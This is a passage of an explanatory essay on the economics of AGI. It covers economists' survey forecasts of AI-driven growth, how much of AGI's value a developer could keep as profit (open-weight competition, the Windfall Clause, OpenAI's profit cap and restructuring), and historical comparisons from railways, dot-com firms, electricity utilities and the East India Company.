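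Nor does the 0.3% mean that economists agree about AI. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. This disagreement has little effect on their growth forecasts because they don't expect rapid progress to change growth much. Their median forecast for 2025 to 2029 is 3.3% with rapid progress and about 2.3% with anything slower. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 6.7% to 20% therefore adds only about 0.13 points to expected growth:

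(0.20 − 0.067) × (3.3 − 2.3) ≈ 0.13

The experts' growth forecasts for the rapid scenario vary far more. The middle half range from 2.9% to 4.5%, a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

If economists expected rapid progress to bring 20% growth, the same disagreement about its probability would move their forecasts by more than two percentage points. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two invented forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to bring 8% growth, compared with 2% otherwise. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth, compared with 2.4% otherwise. In this example, disagreement about AI's pace accounts for 11% of the variance and disagreement about its effects for 3%.

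Comparing economists with AI experts supports the same conclusion as the decomposition. The two groups gave nearly the same average probability to rapid AI progress, 14% and 16% respectively. But if it happens, the median AI expert expects economic growth of 5.3% in 2050, while the median economist expects 3.5%.

### How much the decomposition proves

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their figures may count some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Each scenario covers programming, research, robotics and other abilities, so two people who both assume "rapid progress" may still picture robots of very different quality, or AI that exceeds the threshold for "rapid" by different amounts. If they then forecast different growth, the decomposition attributes the gap to economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, because the written answers suggest that most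 people who departed from the scenarios made the same change, assuming better software and worse robots.

A larger problem is that the scenarios specify AI's abilities only at the end of 2030, so a forecast for 2050 also depends on 20 further years of progress that the survey left open. If one economist expects progress to stall after 2030 and another expects it to continue, they disagree about AI, but the decomposition can't separate this from a disagreement about economics. The 2030 forecasts avoid that problem, but they cover average growth from 2025 to 2029, and in the rapid scenario the most capable machines might arrive only at the end of that period or after it.

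The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, although economists disagree a good deal about which is more likely. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario less than a 17% chance, and a quarter gave it 60% or more. Merging the two probably matters less, because their median growth forecasts are close, at 2.0% and 2.6%. Moving 43 points of probability, the gap between 17% and 60%, from one scenario to the other changes expected growth by only about 0.26 percentage points. Economists' forecasts within the moderate scenario alone differ by more than that.

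Extreme views have little influence on the combined forecasts. To keep a few outliers from dominating, Karger and colleagues counted any growth forecast above 10% as 10%. They also removed mathematically inconsistent answers, including 16% of the economists' growth forecasts for 2050. A forecaster could fail this check by giving rapid progress a high probability and a large effect while still giving a narrow overall range. Some of the removed answers may therefore have come from the people who thought AI's pace mattered most.

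Karger and colleagues' sample may be missing people with strong views. They invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3%) completed the survey. They excluded 26 of these, who did not meet the criteria for their group. They adjusted the economists' results for experience and continent, but could not adjust for what the people who declined believe about AI. They also say their respondents may not represent those in the industry who expect the fastest progress.

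The survey is good evidence that mainstream economists disagree about what capable AI would do to the economy. It is much weaker evidence against Cunningham's explanation of the gap between 0.07 points and 30%, because few people with forecasts at the upper end took part and the cap reduced the weight of those who did.

### Why economists expect ordinary growth from extraordinary machines

In the rapid scenario, machines are better than people at most work, and just as cheap and reliable. Models in which AI can do nearly all work often predict growth of 20% or 30%, but the median economist expects 3.5% in the rapid scenario, which is less than the US averaged between 1951 and 1973.

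The economists' most common reason for their forecasts was that new technologies take decades to spread, as electricity did. They also cited an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change, and the years it takes to build power stations, chip factories and data centres. Some pointed out that no developed country has ever sustained growth above 10%. Others thought rapid progress might reduce output by causing unrest, war or a loss of control over AI, or by making people rich enough that they chose not to work.

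Some of these reasons explain the forecast better than others. An older population might lower growth by a percentage point, but that can't explain the difference between 3.5% and 30%. A disaster would be damaging enough to explain it, but a small chance of disaster should lower the bottom of a forecaster's range more than the middle. Delay is a good reason to expect little extra growth by 2030. But by 2050 firms would have had about 20 years to adopt the machines, and the median forecast for the rapid scenario is still only 3.5%, up from 3.3% for 2030. The median AI expert's forecast rises more, from 3.7% to 5.3%.

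Two further points make the economists' forecast less strange. If progress is rapid, they expect output per hour to grow by 4.0% a year in 2050, about twice the current rate, but they also expect fewer people to be working. The survey covered only 2025 to 2029 and 2045 to 2049, so it could miss a boom in between. An economist might expect very fast growth in the 2030s, then a slowdown once a few tasks that only people can do limit growth. A forecast of 3.5% for 2050 would fit that view, though none of the common reasons describes it.

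Karger and colleagues suggest another explanation, that respondents *anchored* on the past. Anchoring means starting from a number one has just seen and adjusting it too little. The survey's web page prominently displayed past data for the quantities respondents had to forecast. Someone who sees decades of growth near 2% or 3% may think 4% is a bold forecast.

The forecasts for particular jobs fit this explanation. Karger and colleagues asked respondents to rank occupations by how much employment would grow or shrink by 2030. The economists' rankings showed no statistically significant change when they assumed rapid progress, and were unrelated to a standard measure of how exposed each occupation is to language models. Economists also expected business and analytical workers to make up 20% of the labour force in 2050 after rapid progress, about the same as today. This forecast is hard to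 reconcile with AI that outperforms every paralegal and clerk, unless firms hardly use it or the people who lose this work find similar jobs. However, each respondent ranked only ten of 43 occupation groups, so the survey could have missed moderate differences.

Some respondents may also have treated the rapid scenario as a better version of today's AI. Cunningham (2026) admits in *Taking AGI Literally* to having made this mistake, working on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people can. Cunningham concluded that it might happen, and that if it did, "things would go bananas". An economist who gives the rapid scenario a 14% chance has little reason to spend hours imagining it in detail.

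However, basing forecasts on the past is often sensible. Superforecasters, who have the best measured record in the survey, cited historical growth as their main reason. Computers changed nearly every office, yet US output per person kept growing at about 2% a year, and several well-known warnings of mass unemployment have so far been wrong. A forecaster who weighed this evidence carefully might give the same 3.5% as one who only glanced at the chart. Researchers could test for anchoring by hiding the chart from a random half of respondents. If that half gave much higher forecasts for the rapid scenario, the chart would be part of the explanation.

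Even a careful forecaster could rely too much on history. Past technologies took over some tasks and left people to do the rest. In the rapid scenario, machines can do most of the remaining tasks too, so it has no close historical precedent. The economists' forecasts are therefore more informative about the slow and moderate scenarios, which resemble earlier waves of automation, than about the rapid one.

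### Later evidence from 2026

In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put a shorter version of the questions to its regular expert panel. Karger and colleagues compare the answers of its 54 economists with those of their own 69:

| Economists' median answer | Main survey | Panel, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress by 2030 | 10% | 20% |
| Growth in 2030, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% |
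| Growth in 2050, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Growth in 2050 if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Participation rate in 2050 if rapid | 55.0% | 55.0% |

(The median of 10% in the main survey is lower than the average of 14% because a few economists gave much higher probabilities.)

The panel's economists thought rapid progress twice as likely as the other group did, yet their overall forecast for 2030 was the same, as the decomposition would lead one to expect. Recent news about AI may have raised their probabilities, but the two groups also had different members, and Karger and colleagues can't separate these explanations. The panel's 51 computer scientists expected rapid progress to have larger effects. Their median forecast for 2050 was 5.5% growth and a 50% participation rate, and a quarter of them expected no more than 30% of adults to be in the labour force.

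In the slow scenario, AI can do half of day-long freelance programming jobs by 2030. By November 2026, the best public models already had 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's tasks, meaning they were expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert that long. METR's tasks are tidier than freelance work, and the scenario also covers robots and research, so slow progress overall is still possible. But an economist who gave the slow scenario a 39% chance in late 2025 should probably give it less now, at least for software.

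In July 2026 a group of economists published "We Must Act Now", a short statement supported by the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. It warned that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster (Fortune, 2026). The statement gives no probabilities, so it doesn't contradict the survey. An economist who thought such a transformation was possible but unlikely could sign it and still forecast growth of 2.5%.

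## How much of AGI's value its developer would keep as profit

A growth forecast doesn't show who would receive the extra output. A company could build AGI, add trillions of dollars to the world economy and still lose money, or it could earn more than any company in history.

### Value, revenue and profit

Suppose a client pays $50 for an hour of an accountant's work. A developer offers an AI system that does the same work for $10, and running it costs $8 in chips and electricity. Each hour creates $42 of value, which is the $50 the client used to pay minus the $8 of resources the system uses. The client keeps $40 and the developer keeps $2 as profit. The developer's $10 of revenue is not enough information to calculate either the value created or the profit.

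The developer must also pay for research and training. If it sells 400 million hours in a year, it earns $800 million more than its running costs. If research and training cost $1 billion that year, the developer loses $200 million while its customers gain $16 billion.

OpenAI took in $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 but spent $2.22 for every dollar it earned, according to PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026), and so lost nearly $7 billion. Some of that spending may pay off later, since a company must build its next model before it can sell it.

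### Multiplying the unknowns

A simple formula separates the questions that a profit forecast must answer:

yearly profit = world output × proportion AGI adds × share AI developers keep as profit × one firm's part of that share

World output is about $120 trillion a year. The low and high columns below span a wide but defensible range for each of the other three terms, and the middle column uses roughly the geometric mean of the low and high values.

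| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion AGI adds to world output | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Share AI developers keep as profit | 2% | 9% | 40% |
| One firm's part of that share | 10% | 30% | 90% |
| The firm's yearly profit | $2.4 billion | $320 billion | $43 trillion |

The highest profit is 18,000 times the lowest. AGI's effect on output accounts for a factor of 100, so knowing that effect exactly would still leave a 180-fold range.

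The last two terms, the share of the value that developers keep and one firm's portion of that share, also tend to move together. If several firms build equally good systems, competition lowers the share that developers keep and divides it among more firms. If one firm leads alone, both terms rise. Very low and very high profits are therefore more likely than they would be if the two terms varied independently. However, a firm without rivals can charge more, which has an opposing effect because fewer people then use the system and it adds less to output.

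Even $2.4 billion isn't a true minimum, since a developer can lose money for years.

### What innovators have usually kept

The 2% in the low column comes from a 2004 study by the economist William Nordhaus. He estimated that innovators in US business since the Second World War had kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Nearly all the rest went to customers through lower prices and better products.

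Innovators keep so little partly because their advantage fades. Nordhaus estimated that they keep about 7% of an innovation's value at first, and that their profit then shrinks by about 20% a year as others copy the idea or improve on it. If an innovation is worth $100 to society every year, the innovator earns $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 in the tenth.

Nordhaus used the dot-com boom to show what happens when investors assume that firms will keep most of the value they create. He imagined a "new economy" that made up 5% of output and whose productivity growth jumped from 5% to 15% a year. At first it would create about $75 billion of extra value a year. If its firms could keep 90% of that value, their shares would be worth about $6 trillion more, close to the actual rise in such shares between 1995 and 2000. If they kept 2.2% and everything else stayed the same,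 the rise would be about $150 billion.

The 2.2% estimate is an average over thousands of innovations, many of which anyone could copy. A company with a patent on an important drug can keep a far larger share for a time. Even a low share could bring a large profit. If AGI doubled world output and its developers kept 2.2% of the gain, together they would earn $2.6 trillion a year.

### Rivals and open-weight models

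Competition between equally good systems pushes the price towards the running cost, which is $8 an hour in the accounting example. A developer with a better system can charge extra only for the additional savings it provides. Suppose the best system would save a client $42 an hour if sold at its running cost, and another system that anyone can run would save $38. The developer of the best system can then charge at most $4 an hour above its running cost, about a tenth of the $42 in value that AI creates.

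Open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, give customers an alternative to a leading developer's model. Many companies can host the same open model, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of running it. How much a leading developer can charge therefore depends on how far its best model is ahead of the best open one.

Researchers usually express this gap as a lag, the time since a closed model first reached the open model's score. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses an index of general ability, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's time horizons. Others have looked only at cybersecurity, including Epoch AI in *Open-weight models* and the UK government's AI institute, whose estimate Semafor reported in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

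| What the estimate covers | Source | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, October 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 months |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 3 months |
| Length of task, 2026 | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity, August 2026 | Semafor | 4–7 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |

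The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. This is possibly because developers of open models trained them on material that resembles the public tests. Raschka also notes that companies may reach a score with unreleased models before they release one that matches it.

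If a model costs $3 billion to develop and leads its open rivals for four months, it must earn $750 million a month above its running costs to recover that cost in that time. Nordhaus estimated that innovators' profits used to fade by a fifth in a year. An AI model may lose most of its advantage in less than six months, so its developer can stay ahead only by paying for another model.

For many customers, the leader's advantage may not matter. Mozilla calculates that a 4.4-month lag lets the best closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones. Both are good enough for tasks of less than about eight hours, so the leader can charge extra only for longer work. Mozilla also found that the length of tasks models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months.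 But METR has since estimated that the doubling time for the best public models is about 3.6 months, which would mean open models are improving no faster than closed ones.

Leading developers can still charge a premium. In September 2026, one open model scored two points below Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely used index at 30% of the price, according to Mozilla. The price difference can be much larger. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, beat Fable 5 at designing web pages and cost $4.40 per million output tokens (the fragments of text by which AI companies charge), compared with $50 for Fable 5. This comparison comes from 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on a study by the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Prices per token exaggerate or understate the difference in the cost of a job if one model needs more tokens to do it.

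Many customers pay a premium for proprietary models, but many others use open ones. Anthropic's revenue reached a rate of more than $65 billion a year in 2026, largely from programming and similar work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that the best open models can now do much of that work. They also report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was handling more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August. That was twice the volume OpenAI sold to software developers at the end of March.

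This competition will last only if someone keeps paying to train models and then gives them away. Companies can have a commercial reason to do so. When the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand exceeded its computing capacity and it stopped accepting new subscribers within three days. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing the model's weights lets other companies run it on their own hardware, so it can spread much further. That reason may no longer be enough if a single model costs tens of billions of dollars to train. Governments could also stop the release of open models because users can remove their safeguards. Mozilla says officials in Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. They might decide differently about an open model that could do most intellectual work.

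### What suppliers take

Developers also have to pay the companies that supply chips, electricity and data centres. If chips are scarce and several developers could each earn $42 from an hour's use of one, they will bid up the rent until the chip's owner receives most of the $42. The developers then make little profit, even if their customers pay high prices.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the hardware to supply it, which puts the owners of that hardware in a strong position. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a 'Risk Factor' Ahead of Potential IPO*, OpenAI has told investors that Microsoft provides "a substantial portion of our financing and compute".

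A single contract can move a large part of the profit from one company to another. In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft capped OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at $38 billion, which PitchBook estimates will save OpenAI between $70 billion and $97 billion by 2030. The change did not affect what OpenAI's models could do or how much value they created.

### The case for high profits

People who expect a developer to keep much more usually assume that its lead will grow. If AI does most AI research, the company with the best system should improve fastest. Its lead could become more valuable even if its rivals stayed the same number of months behind. At METR's current doubling time, a model four months ahead can handle tasks about 2.2 times as long as its rivals' models can. If automated research made everyone's progress four times as fast, a four-month lead would equal 16 months of progress at today's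 pace, and the leader's model could handle tasks about 22 times as long.

Growth economists haven't settled whether AI research would speed itself up in this way. Even if it did, rivals could use AI in their research too, including the leader's own product if it was on sale, and copying a method is usually easier than discovering it. A bigger lead is also worth more only if customers have work that the second-best system can't do. The lag in general ability has stayed at about three or four months since late 2025, although companies were already using AI heavily in their research by then. This is evidence against a rapidly widening lead so far, but it is weak evidence about what would happen once AI did nearly all the research.

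Another argument for high profits is that computing power is scarce. A rival can copy a model quickly but can't serve a billion customers without hardware, as Moonshot found. Sam Altman wrote in a May 2025 letter that OpenAI could not supply nearly as much AI as the world wanted (OpenAI, 2025). A developer that owned most of the world's suitable chips could charge well above cost even if everyone had equally good models. Good current evidence supports this argument, but the high profits would go to whoever owns the chips, and most developers rent at least some of theirs. High prices also encourage companies to build more chip factories, so the profits may shrink within several years.

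Customers might also find it hard to leave. Suppose a company has built its software and records around one developer's system, and moving to a rival would cost $1 million and save $200,000 a year. It would take five years to recover the cost, so the company may stay and pay the higher price. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) adds that a general AI system can apply what it learns from data in one field to neighbouring fields, which favours large firms that work in many of them.

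But AGI could make it much easier for customers to switch suppliers. A system that can do any programming job could move a customer's software and records to a rival in days. The heavy use of open models in 2026 suggests that many customers can already switch when the price difference is large enough. O'Keefe and colleagues also recognise limits to their argument. If AI learns to need less data, or if its skills don't transfer well between fields, a different firm might dominate each industry. AI developers as a group would then keep a large share of the value, but no single firm would receive most of it.

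A developer could earn the most by keeping its best system and using it to compete with its potential customers. In the accounting example, the developer makes $2 an hour when it sells the system for $10. If it opened its own accounting firm and charged $45, it would still be cheaper than the human accountants and would make $37 an hour. It could do the same in drug design, software or finance.

This plan depends on the lead lasting. If a rival had a similar system, it could open its own accounting firm, and the price would again fall towards $8. The developer would also need things a good model doesn't provide, such as licences, laboratories for drug trials and the trust of clients. The chips it used for its own businesses couldn't also serve paying customers, whose money it may need to train the next model. A developer could follow this plan much more easily once it had a large and durable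 lead than while trying to build one.

### The Windfall Clause

Since nobody can forecast this profit well, some people have written agreements whose terms depend on its size. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise to donate part of their profits if those profits became enormous. They suggested that a profit should count as a "windfall" once it reaches 1% of world output. Measuring profit against world output keeps the threshold meaningful if AI makes the whole economy much larger.

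Their example works like income tax, with a higher rate on each successive band of profit:

| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Part of the profit in this band that the firm donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A firm whose profits equaled 2% of world output would give away about a tenth of them. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues placed only one existing firm, the Saudi state oil company Saudi Aramco, above the first band, and they found no firm in history that would have reached the third.

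Of the firms in the earlier profit calculation, the one with $2.4 billion in profit would owe nothing under the clause, and the one with $320 billion would owe about $1.9 billion. The firm with $43 trillion would owe almost $14 trillion, about a third of its profit. A company can therefore agree to the clause without deciding which forecast it believes. O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that US company law permits directors to sign, because a windfall is unlikely and the promise could win goodwill from staff, customers and governments straight away. By the same reasoning, the promise would be much more expensive for a company that came to expect a windfall, so the best time to ask companies to sign is before anyone expects one.

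The amount donated depends heavily on how many firms share the market. If one company made profits equal to 9% of world output, it would donate 1.6% of world output. If ten companies split the same profits equally, they would donate only 0.08% in total. The clause also uses reported profit, so a company that spent its income on research and training might owe little while its value and influence grew.

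No leading AI company is known to have signed a windfall clause. The Centre for the Governance of AI, where O'Keefe and colleagues wrote *The Windfall Clause*, still describes the clause as a policy proposal.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind. When OpenAI (2019) created a company that could take investors' money, it limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and any profit beyond the investors' limits would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI negotiated a separate limit with each later investor, and *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* reports that Altman described the limit in 2021 as "single digits now".

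Altman explained in 2020 why OpenAI had capped its investors' profits. If OpenAI succeeded, he said, it might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything that people could ever reach, and no one group of investors should have that. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes the remark. Thezvi's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* quotes the journalist Garrison Lovely, who reported the economist Anton Korinek's estimate that AGI could be worth between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion to the world. Under Korinek's assumptions about OpenAI's share, the company would be worth $30.9 trillion. With the cap in place, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that and the nonprofit most of it.

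In his May 2025 letter announcing that OpenAI would drop the cap, Altman wrote that it had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort" but not with "many great AGI companies". OpenAI had changed its forecast of its own share of the profits. But competition alone doesn't explain the decision. If rivals kept OpenAI's profits modest, the cap would never take effect and would cost investors nothing. Investors would pay more for uncapped shares only if they saw some chance of profits above the cap. OpenAI also wanted their money because Altman expected it to need hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps trillions.

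The new structure took effect in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all owners now hold ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. It will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares this with the old arrangement, in which the nonprofit held about 2% of the company and the right to all profits above the caps.

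The exchange makes the nonprofit richer if OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful company and probably poorer if it becomes an extraordinary one. The real limits are secret, so this example assumes they allowed investors and staff to receive $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received about $10 billion from its old 2% stake and would receive $130 billion from its new one. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received at least $9 trillion under the old rules. Under the new ones, it would receive $2.6 trillion plus the value of the extra shares, though OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many it would issue. Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the 15-year deadline gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed over caution.

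The old company's operating agreement also advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it was "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world", as Crouse (2025) reports in *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. Even a correct forecast of profit in dollars could therefore mislead an investor. If AGI made most goods nearly free, a fortune would buy little that other people lacked, apart from things that stayed scarce, such as land. Governments might also tax away most of the profit before shareholders received it. The restructuring replaced the interests covered by that warning with ordinary shares, and OpenAI has since made plans to sell shares to the public.

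## Whether today's technology companies are a good guide

An investor who wants to value OpenAI's shares can't look up what earlier AGI developers earned, because there haven't been any. The obvious substitutes are Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which also grew out of new technologies and are now among the most profitable companies in history. Comparing a new case with similar old ones is usually a good way to forecast, but it can fail badly if they differ in important ways.

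### The outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and a small team in Israel were writing a school course on judgment. Kahneman asked the members how long it would take, and all guessed between one and a half and two and a half years. Then he asked one of them, an expert on school courses, how similar teams had done. The expert replied that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had not used this knowledge in his own guess. The team took eight years. Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes an interview in which Kahneman traced the forecasting method in its title to this experience.

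Kahneman and Amos Tversky called a forecast based on the details of one's own plan the *inside view*, and one based on the results of similar cases the *outside view*. According to a summary by the Swiss university EPFL, they thought that ignoring past results was perhaps the major source of error in forecasting. To take the outside view, a forecaster chooses a class of past cases, finds how their results varied, and judges where the new case probably falls in that range.

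The method has a good record. *Planning Fallacy* describes a study of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before it, which is when they said they usually finished. *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that the American Planning Association has recommended the method since 2005. Collins, in *The outside view*, cites research on private equity investors in which forecasts based on a broad class of cases did better than those based on a few familiar ones.

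That last result is a reason not to judge OpenAI only by Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which people think of because they succeeded. A fair comparison would also include AltaVista, Netscape, Yahoo and MySpace, each of which led its market for a time and then lost that lead.

### One case, many classes

A broader class still requires judgment, because every case belongs to many classes. A 60-year-old who smokes and runs marathons is both a smoker, and so likely to die early, and a marathon runner, and so likely to live long. The logician John Venn described this difficulty in 1866, and philosophers now call it the *reference class problem*. Hans Reichenbach later proposed using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. An insurer may have records of several hundred smokers who run. But the narrowest class for OpenAI, companies that have built AGI, is empty. A forecaster must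 use a broader one, and the candidates give very different answers:

| Class | What the owners have usually earned |
|---|---|
| Leading software and internet companies | High profits for decades |
| Builders of new networks, such as railways | Large losses for many, good returns for some |
| Electricity suppliers | A steady return set by regulators |
| Wartime builders of nuclear weapons | The fee the government agreed to pay |
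| Innovators in general | About 2% of the value they created |

A forecaster can mix the classes instead of choosing one. Suppose the question is whether the leading AI developer of 2026 will still earn very high profits in 20 years. The forecaster puts the chance at 60% if software companies are the right guide, 10% if railways are and 5% if electricity suppliers are, and gives the three classes weights of 50%, 30% and 20%:

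0.5 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.2 × 5% = 34%

Swapping the first two weights lowers the answer to 24%. Mixing the classes keeps one vivid comparison from deciding the forecast, but nobody has the data to calculate the weights. The best available method is to ask what caused the profits in each class and whether an AGI developer has the same advantages. *AI is (not) the new* (2026) similarly recommends assessing slogans such as "AI is the new electricity" by comparing specific properties rather than overall impressions.

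### What made the technology companies profitable

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon owe much of their success to five conditions: serving another user costs little, users attract more users, the products help workers rather than replace them, rivals' technology has changed slowly, and governments have mostly been tolerant.

An AI developer's costs rise with use, because every answer takes computing time. A programmer who runs ten AI agents all day may cost a developer hundreds of times as much as someone who asks for a recipe, whereas someone who uses a spreadsheet all day costs Microsoft hardly more than someone who opens it once a month. In this respect an AI developer is more like Amazon, which has to store and deliver parcels, than like Microsoft or Meta. In 2024 Microsoft kept about 45 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating profit, Meta about 42 and Amazon 11.

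Facebook depends on network effects, meaning that it is useful only to people whose friends also use it, and anyone who leaves for a rival leaves those friends behind. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that ChatGPT's early growth is a poor comparison with that of social networks, because a chatbot is useful even to its first user. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, while Facebook took more than four years. But not depending on network effects, which let ChatGPT grow so fast, also makes its users easier to lose, since they give up little when they switch.

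**Helping or replacing workers.** Microsoft charges for office software by the employee. A firm with 100 employees that pays $30 a month for each spends $36,000 a year, and would spend half as much if AGI replaced 50 of them. But a developer that sells the work itself can compete with wages. If those 50 people cost $60,000 a year each, their work costs the firm $3 million a year, more than 80 times its software bill. Past software sales are therefore a poor guide to the size of the market for AGI, although competition may keep the developer from collecting much of that money.

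Google has led web search for more than 20 years, and Windows has dominated office computers for more than 30, but the best open-weight AI models are only months behind the leading models. An AGI that could do AI research might widen its developer's lead, or it might help rivals catch up. None of the four companies had a product that could design its own successor, so their history can't show which is more likely.

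**Governments.** In 2025 a US judge who had ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in search declined to make it sell its browser, Chrome. Governments will probably control AGI more tightly. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins" (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*). A government that believes this may pay a developer generously, but it will also want a say in what the developer builds and who can buy it. Anthropic has already had a dispute with the US government.

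Some advantages of today's technology companies do carry over to AI. A developer with many customers can spread the cost of training a model across all of them, just as Microsoft does with the cost of writing Windows. Brands and habits matter too. Narayanan suggested to the publisher Tim O'Reilly that people may grow attached to a chatbot's personality, giving them a new reason not to switch. Google and Microsoft can also add AI to the phones, browsers and office programs that people already use, which may help them dominate AI as well.

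Even so, the comparison has misled people. In 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $260 billion and Anthropic at $61.5 billion. *Finance and AI Timelines* attributed the gap to OpenAI's better chance of becoming the next Alphabet (Google's owner) or Meta, and expected selling to businesses to be the harder route. But by 2026 Anthropic's yearly revenue was more than $65 billion, which exceeded the company's entire 2025 valuation.

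### Railways, the dot-com boom and electricity

Railways made travel much faster and cheaper, but many of their investors lost money. In Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, companies tripled the length of the network, and the new lines cost more than expected and earned less. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, argues that trustworthy figures could have shown investors that demand would be too low. If AI follows this pattern, its users will gain a great deal while many investors in its data centres lose money.

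But the railway manias didn't all turn out the same way for investors either. In the 1830s promoters pushed for sail-powered trains and for rocket-powered locomotives meant to travel at several hundred miles an hour, as Harford (2025) recounts in *Are bubbles good, actually?*. Yet investors in that mania earned better returns than the market as a whole. A careful investor in 1845 who used it as a guide would have bought railway shares and probably lost money. A third mania in the 1860s involved about as much real investment as the second, in the 1840s, according to Odlyzko, and was another disaster for investors.

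The comparison with railways is weakest on how long the assets last. A railway line can earn money for a century, and a rival can't easily build another beside it. AI chips go out of date within several years, so their owners have much less time to wait for demand. Investors do get more warning now. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, notes that the modern prospectus developed in response to the railway manias. The discussion of these risks takes up about 30% of Anthropic's prospectus.

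Investors in the dot-com boom were right that people would shop, talk and watch films online, but wrong about most of the companies. The Nasdaq share index fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90% before they recovered. An investor who bought every listed internet company in 2000 would have missed two of the biggest winners, Google and Facebook. Google first sold shares to the public in 2004, the year Facebook was founded.

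Telecoms companies also laid far too much fibre-optic cable, partly because some believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Over five years, traffic would grow about 300,000-fold at the first rate and 32-fold at the second.

In *Will all this AI investment pay off?*, Sergey uses rough guesses to apply the dot-com lesson to AGI. He gives an investor a 20% chance of picking the right one of five leading laboratories, and a 20% chance that governments would let its owners keep enough of the gains. After also allowing for the late arrival of AGI, human extinction and the end of money, he puts the chance of a payoff at 2%. Buying shares in all five laboratories would raise this to 10% by removing the risk of picking the wrong one, but only if the winner is among them. The comparison with fibre is weaker, because much of the cable lay unused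 for years, whereas AI companies in 2026 could not get enough computing power to meet demand.

Electricity suppliers transformed almost every industry but earned modest profits. Two sets of wires in every street would be wasteful, so from 1907 US states began to regulate electricity prices, usually in return for a local monopoly. The regulator lets the company recover its costs and earn a set return on its capital. If shareholders have invested $10 billion and the regulator allows 10%, the company earns about $1 billion a year, whether its customers would have paid $20 billion or $200 billion for the electricity.

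AI developers don't yet fit this class, because they compete for the same customers and don't need their own wires to reach them. Regulators would also struggle to set a fair price for a product that changes every few months. The electricity industry would become a better guide if one AI developer got so far ahead that its customers had no real alternative.

### Companies with armies and governments with bombs

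London merchants founded the East India Company in 1600 to trade in spices. In 1765 it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, but this power didn't make its profits secure, and in 1772 it had to ask the government for a loan to avoid bankruptcy. Parliament began to supervise it the next year. By 1803 the company had about 200,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army. Parliament ended its trading business in 1833 and transferred its territory to the Crown in 1858, after a large rebellion in India.

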